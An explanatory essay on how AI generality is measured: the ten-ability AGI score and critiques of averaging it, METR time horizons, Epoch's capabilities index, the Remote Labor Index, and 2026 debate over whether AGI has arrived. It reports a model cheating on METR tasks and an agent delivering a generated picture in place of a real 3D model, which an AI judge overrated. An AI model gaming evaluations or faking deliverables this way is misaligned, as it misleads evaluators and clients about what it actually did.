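A system could master every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to follow a film, remember yesterday's conversation or draw a floor plan. Measuring the breadth of its competence requires testing it on many different things and deciding how to combine the results. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguished tasks, which are measuring instruments, from the abilities they measure, and noted that psychologists have classified human abilities in several ways. In 2025 a group of 33 researchers turned one of these classifications into a score for AI.

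### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat a long string of digits can usually also remember a list of words, psychologists attribute both skills to one ability. As *M3GIA* (2024) describes it, the theory has over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones above them, and a single general factor at the top.

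Hendrycks and colleagues scored systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. They specified tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
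| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
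| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's profile is very jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, because GPT-4 as tested could not process images or sound.

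### What the average hides

Two imaginary office assistants show why the total can mislead. Assistant A scores 90 per cent on all ten abilities, while assistant B scores 100 per cent on nine and zero on storing memories, so both average 90 per cent. If their employer teaches each of them 40 rules for keeping the firm's accounts on Monday, A will have forgotten about four by Tuesday. B will have forgotten all 40, and somebody will have to teach B the rules again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues give much the same warning about a system with B's scores, which they compare to a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

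Another response is to change the average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the ordinary mean lets strengths make up for missing abilities. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, does not, so it gives A 90 per cent and B zero. But it can't distinguish B from a system that can do nothing, which also scores zero. Fourati therefore averages over a range of means, from the ordinary one to ones stricter than the geometric mean, and replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. A would still score 90, and B would fall to about 38.

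These results depend on the number used in place of a zero score. Fourati uses one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Using one hundredth would raise it to about 39 per cent, and no test of GPT-5's memory could show which number is right.

Fourati thinks 24 per cent is realistic partly because it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match. The best models passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 within a year, but a model that still could not store memories could not score above B's 38 on Fourati's measure.

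The equal weights are also open to dispute, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. The older list of human abilities in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI score counts them separately. Merging them would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent. Giving memory storage as much weight as all the other abilities combined would instead lower the score to 32 per cent. Modest changes to the weights therefore have little effect on GPT-5's total, but there is no agreed way to rule out larger changes.

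### Whether people are the right template

The AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory abilities on the human list, including touch and smell, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors and muscles. It includes speed, even though a slow system might still be able to do anything a person can. A LessWrong post, *A bad definition of AGI*, argues that some AGIs might score 100 per cent but not all would have to, because a machine could reach the same competence by a different route.

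Hendrycks and colleagues call some of these routes "capability contortions". A developer can make up for missing long-term memory by putting large amounts of text into the prompt, or for unreliable recall by letting the model search the web. They think this gives a misleading impression of generality, so they switch off external tools in the memory tests. According to the LessWrong post, it is unsurprising that GPT-5 scores zero under these conditions.

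Both sides have a point, because they are assessing different things. One storage task is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, which a harness that saves notes could do easily. An employer would reasonably count the notes, as they would a person's diary. A researcher studying the network itself would learn more from the zero, because the network had learned nothing from the conversation. The zero also matters more for long jobs, where saved notes are a poorer substitute for learning.

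A more basic limitation is that a high score would not show that a system can learn something new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score measures coverage of different areas but does not require skills to transfer to new conditions. As Chollet's argument about skill gained through training implies, a model trained for each of the ten abilities could still be very poor at an eleventh. ARC-AGI tests the ability to learn something new, but over a much narrower range of tasks.

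The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score above zero on some of the abilities where GPT-5 scored zero. One is adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, and later models did this well in ARC-AGI-3. But adaptation is worth only one point, and better play within a game would not raise the score for storing memories.

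### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind had taken a different approach in 2023. Its researchers Morris and colleagues ranked systems by how many people they outperform:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
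| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" applies its levels separately to narrow and general systems, so AlphaZero can be superhuman at board games without having any rank as a general system. The paper rates ChatGPT as an emerging AGI.

The levels clarify how well a system has to perform, but not on how many tasks. Suppose a system beats 99 per cent of skilled adults at seven kinds of task out of ten, but only 20 per cent of them at the other three. It rates as a virtuoso if it has to reach that level on most tasks, but not even as competent if it has to do so on all of them. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds the requirement of a "wide range" of tasks vague and considers the list of ten abilities an improvement. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), Google DeepMind has since published its own classification of ten cognitive domains and offered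 $200,000 in a contest to develop tests.

### What a time horizon measures

METR compares systems on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It gives AI agents a set of mostly software tasks, finds out how long people take, and fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures. In a simple form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person would take and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of five hours does not mean that the agent can work alone for five hours. It may finish, or fail, in a few minutes.

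On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two figures determine the whole curve (*b* is about 0.58), so they can be used to calculate how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
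| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last rows are extrapolations, so the seven-second figure is not reliable enough to plan around. But the horizon already drops sharply between 50 and 80 per cent success. If Opus 4.5 had failed at a constant rate per minute, its 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. It failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict, probably because some of them, though quick for a person, needed something it was bad at.

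How much this matters depends on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to check a 27-minute task and redoes the one in five that fail. Each task then takes an average of 5 + 0.2 × 27, or about 10 minutes of human time, a saving of more than half. If nobody checks, a fifth of the results are wrong. The 50 per cent horizon is still useful to a firm that can spot failures quickly, but a firm that can't may need a success rate above 80 per cent.

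The estimates also depend on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. On the new set, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Opus 4.5 has an 80 per cent horizon of about 49 minutes instead of 27, while its 50 per cent horizon is still close to five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reaches about 12 hours at 50 per cent but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent, which suggests that reliability improved more slowly than the 50 per cent horizon. However, the 95 per cent interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from about 5 to 61 hours, so the difference could be partly chance.

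### Why the 2026 measurements became unreliable

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger set was nearly saturated, and METR needed to design longer tasks.

With GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR also had to decide how to count cheating, which it detected more often than in any public model it had evaluated before. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the three results.

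| How METR counted attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which left little to constrain the upper end of the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research work, so the longer horizons would be a poor guide to its abilities.

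According to Metavert, the latest update logged on METR's page in early October was still the one from 8 May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a newer measurement, of how long a task Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the curve no longer fitted well. The testers had to add ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate.

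### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor, the top layer of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Similarly, an AI model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science questions too.

Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In outline, it gives each model one ability score *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, then looks for the values that best fit

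expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. To take invented numbers, let *a* be 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 would get 88 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 12 per cent on one of difficulty 160. This allows Epoch AI to compare models that never took the same test. If an old model took only the easy benchmark, a new one took only the hard one, and a third took both, the third model's results connect the two scales.

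Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists the original GPT-4 at about 126 on the index, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and Claude Fable 5 at 162. GPT-5.5 Pro scores less than a point below Fable 5, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the index cannot reliably rank the two.

A single number would fit badly if every model had its own unrelated mixture of strengths. It fits fairly well, which is evidence of a general factor among models, but not evidence that learning one skill gives a model another. Suppose a company trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess and shogi on small, medium and large budgets. Larger budgets would produce better networks for both games, so the company's chess and shogi scores would rise together, even though training on one game would do nothing to improve play in the other.

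Something similar could produce much of the pattern in language models. Companies with more money train larger models on more text about everything, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that closely link various AI capabilities to the amount of computing used in pretraining. To detect transfer, a researcher has to train a model on one skill and test it on a different one. Zhao and colleagues did this and found that training on code alone improved their models' mathematics.

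A general factor is also compatible with severe jaggedness, because factor analysis only uses differences between models. If all models score zero on storing memories, the analysis will not detect that the ability is missing.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for abrupt jumps in what models can do at work. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 job tasks. The study found mostly broad, continuous improvement, as one would expect if models differ largely in general ability. But it covered only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out much of the unevenness that appears when a job involves drawings, sound or specialised software.

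### Whole pieces of paid work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on complete freelance projects, such as product designs, animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the Upwork platform. Each includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median completion time for the freelancers was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

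Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's. Each judges whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
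| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in under a year, but the agents also got more support over that time. At launch each agent could spend $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later setup with $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. In that setup, a second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The last three rows of the table therefore measure the models with much more help than the agents had at launch. Those three rows can be compared with each other more fairly, though not perfectly, because the testers set the limits so that few projects would reach them.

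Fable 5 still failed on about five projects out of six. One project was to redesign a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its rounded prongs looked amateurish. Another was to turn a scanned plan and some photographs into a dimensioned floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

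Such fakes are a problem for automated testing. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human one. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 from people, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 per cent, compared with 8.3. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overrated the new ones. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and agents are still bad at using such programs. A self-improving system that relied on this judge could learn to make more convincing fakes instead of improving its work.

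The results also show limits to where METR's time horizons apply. Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. An agent may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. The time a person needs predicts difficulty for agents fairly well in programming, where tasks resemble one another, but poorly across work this varied.

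Passing every project would not show that an AI could replace freelancers, because the test excludes work that requires talking to the client, and a large part of a designer's job is finding out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this test and two similar ones, GDPval and APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but considered the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

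### Whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI presented the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the start of an AGI era. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections besides ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra an AGI. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, noticed that OpenAI had changed published figures after the launch, including a rate of false statements, which it changed from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then back. They suspected "benchmaxxing", repeating a test under slightly different conditions in search of the best score.

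Independent tests were less favorable to Astra than OpenAI's own. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, and Astra ranked below Sol on the firm's version of GDPval, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. These results weaken the case that Astra is a turning point, but they don't show whether it is an AGI, because it could be one without outperforming Sol if Sol already was one.

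The consultancy Forrester accepted the label, with a qualification, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It had published a definition of AGI 13 months earlier and thought it more honest to apply that definition than to change it. Forrester also notes that current models do not negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build shared understanding as a colleague does. Todd mentions similar gaps, such as trouble with Pokémon games that children can finish and weakness at original research and running a company. Forrester and Todd seem to disagree more about what "AGI" should mean than about what the systems can do.

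A 2026 article in *Nature* argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. People can lose an ability and remain intelligent, so the fact that models lack some human abilities does not by itself refute this. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new conscious memories, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. A language model with no long-term memory might likewise be intelligent within each conversation. But Molaison needed care for the rest of his life and could not have learned a new profession. If general intelligence means being able to reason well about many subjects, there is a strong case that the best models of 2026 have it. If it includes learning an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, none of these tests shows that the models can do so.

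Many researchers still treat AGI as a future goal. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who include Shane Legg, think it may come within the next decade. Whether a seed AI counts as AGI matters less than how much it can help build its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" separately from AGI, as an AI that can carry out the entire development of much better AI systems without people, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI.
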